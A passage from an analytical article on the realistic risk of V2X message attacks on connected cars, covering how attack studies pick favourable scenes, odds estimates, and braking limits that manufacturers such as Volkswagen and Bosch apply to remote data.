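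Position errors also make subtle attacks less useful and crude ones harder to recognise. If the positions of the cars involved are uncertain by two metres, an attacker can't reliably move a parked car's apparent position by half a metre. But the receiver then has to tolerate two-metre errors, and unintentional errors already produce ghost vehicles, so a false object can pass as an ordinary mistake.

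### Scenes that suit the attacker

Guo and colleagues filtered their routes to make the cause of a failure clear. Attack studies also choose their scenes, but often because the attack needs a target close to the receiver, a blocked view or, as in the closed-loop tests of the pose-shift attack, a car in the next lane.

This choice is reasonable for showing that an attack is possible, but the resulting success rate doesn't describe the risk to an ordinary driver. Suppose one in 100 encounters between an attacker and an equipped car offers a suitable scene, and the attack then works 75% of the time. The attack would succeed in 0.75% of encounters with equipped cars. If 1% of vehicles are equipped, the attacker would have to meet about 10,000 vehicles to find one equipped car in a suitable position.

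A patient attacker can improve these odds a lot by waiting at a junction known to have a blocked view, or by following a particular car until a single opportunity comes. Relaxing this assumption therefore lowers the estimated risk from random or impulsive attacks much more than the estimated risk to a chosen victim.

### How hard a car may brake on a message

Many attack studies assume that the receiving car acts on remote data. Most cars on sale with V2X only display a warning, but some Volkswagens already act on the data. Volkswagen says that with the optional Travel Assist system, adaptive cruise control can use V2X information as a "virtual sensor" and slow the car for the end of a traffic queue that isn't yet visible.

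This is the clearest case of premise 3 in a car that people can buy, because the car changes its speed before its own sensors have detected the reason. Volkswagen doesn't say how strongly the car slows or whether it needs reports from more than one sender, only that the function stays "within the system limits". Euro NCAP's cruise control tests cover braking up to 5 metres per second squared, so those limits could allow firm braking.

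No production car appears to make a full emergency stop on V2V data alone, and safety engineering gives manufacturers a strong reason not to build one. Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations*, explain that standard V2X messages can't trigger full emergency braking under functional-safety rules, which set strict reliability standards for any part whose failure could cause serious harm. The study, led by the supplier Bosch, treats partial braking of up to 4 metres per second squared as exempt.

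Such a limit would make a false warning much less dangerous for the traffic behind. In the earlier example, a driver who followed one second behind at 100 km/h and took 1.5 seconds to react hit the braking car in front. If the front car brakes at only 4 metres per second squared and the driver behind still brakes at 7, the gap shrinks from about 28 metres to 17 and the cars don't collide. The false warning would still slow the front car by 29 km/h in two seconds, which is enough to start a wave of braking in dense traffic.

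The limit would do less against attacks that cause only moderate braking, such as the pose-shift attack, where average braking in closed loop stayed below the exempt level. A designer would also have to apply the limit to every decision that depends on remote data. If the software merges all the data into one list of objects, the emergency brake may have no way to separate the objects the car detected itself from the rest.

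Manufacturers have a good safety reason to let cars brake in response to messages. CARIAD, citing a study by Zimmermann and colleagues, says partial braking based on V2X could prevent 80% of the real crash situations the study simulated. The simulation assumed that every vehicle had V2X and that the radio worked perfectly, so the estimated benefit depends on some of the same favourable conditions as the attacks. If manufacturers act on such results, more cars will slow down for hazards their own sensors can't detect, possibly well before there are enough connected cars to check one another's reports.
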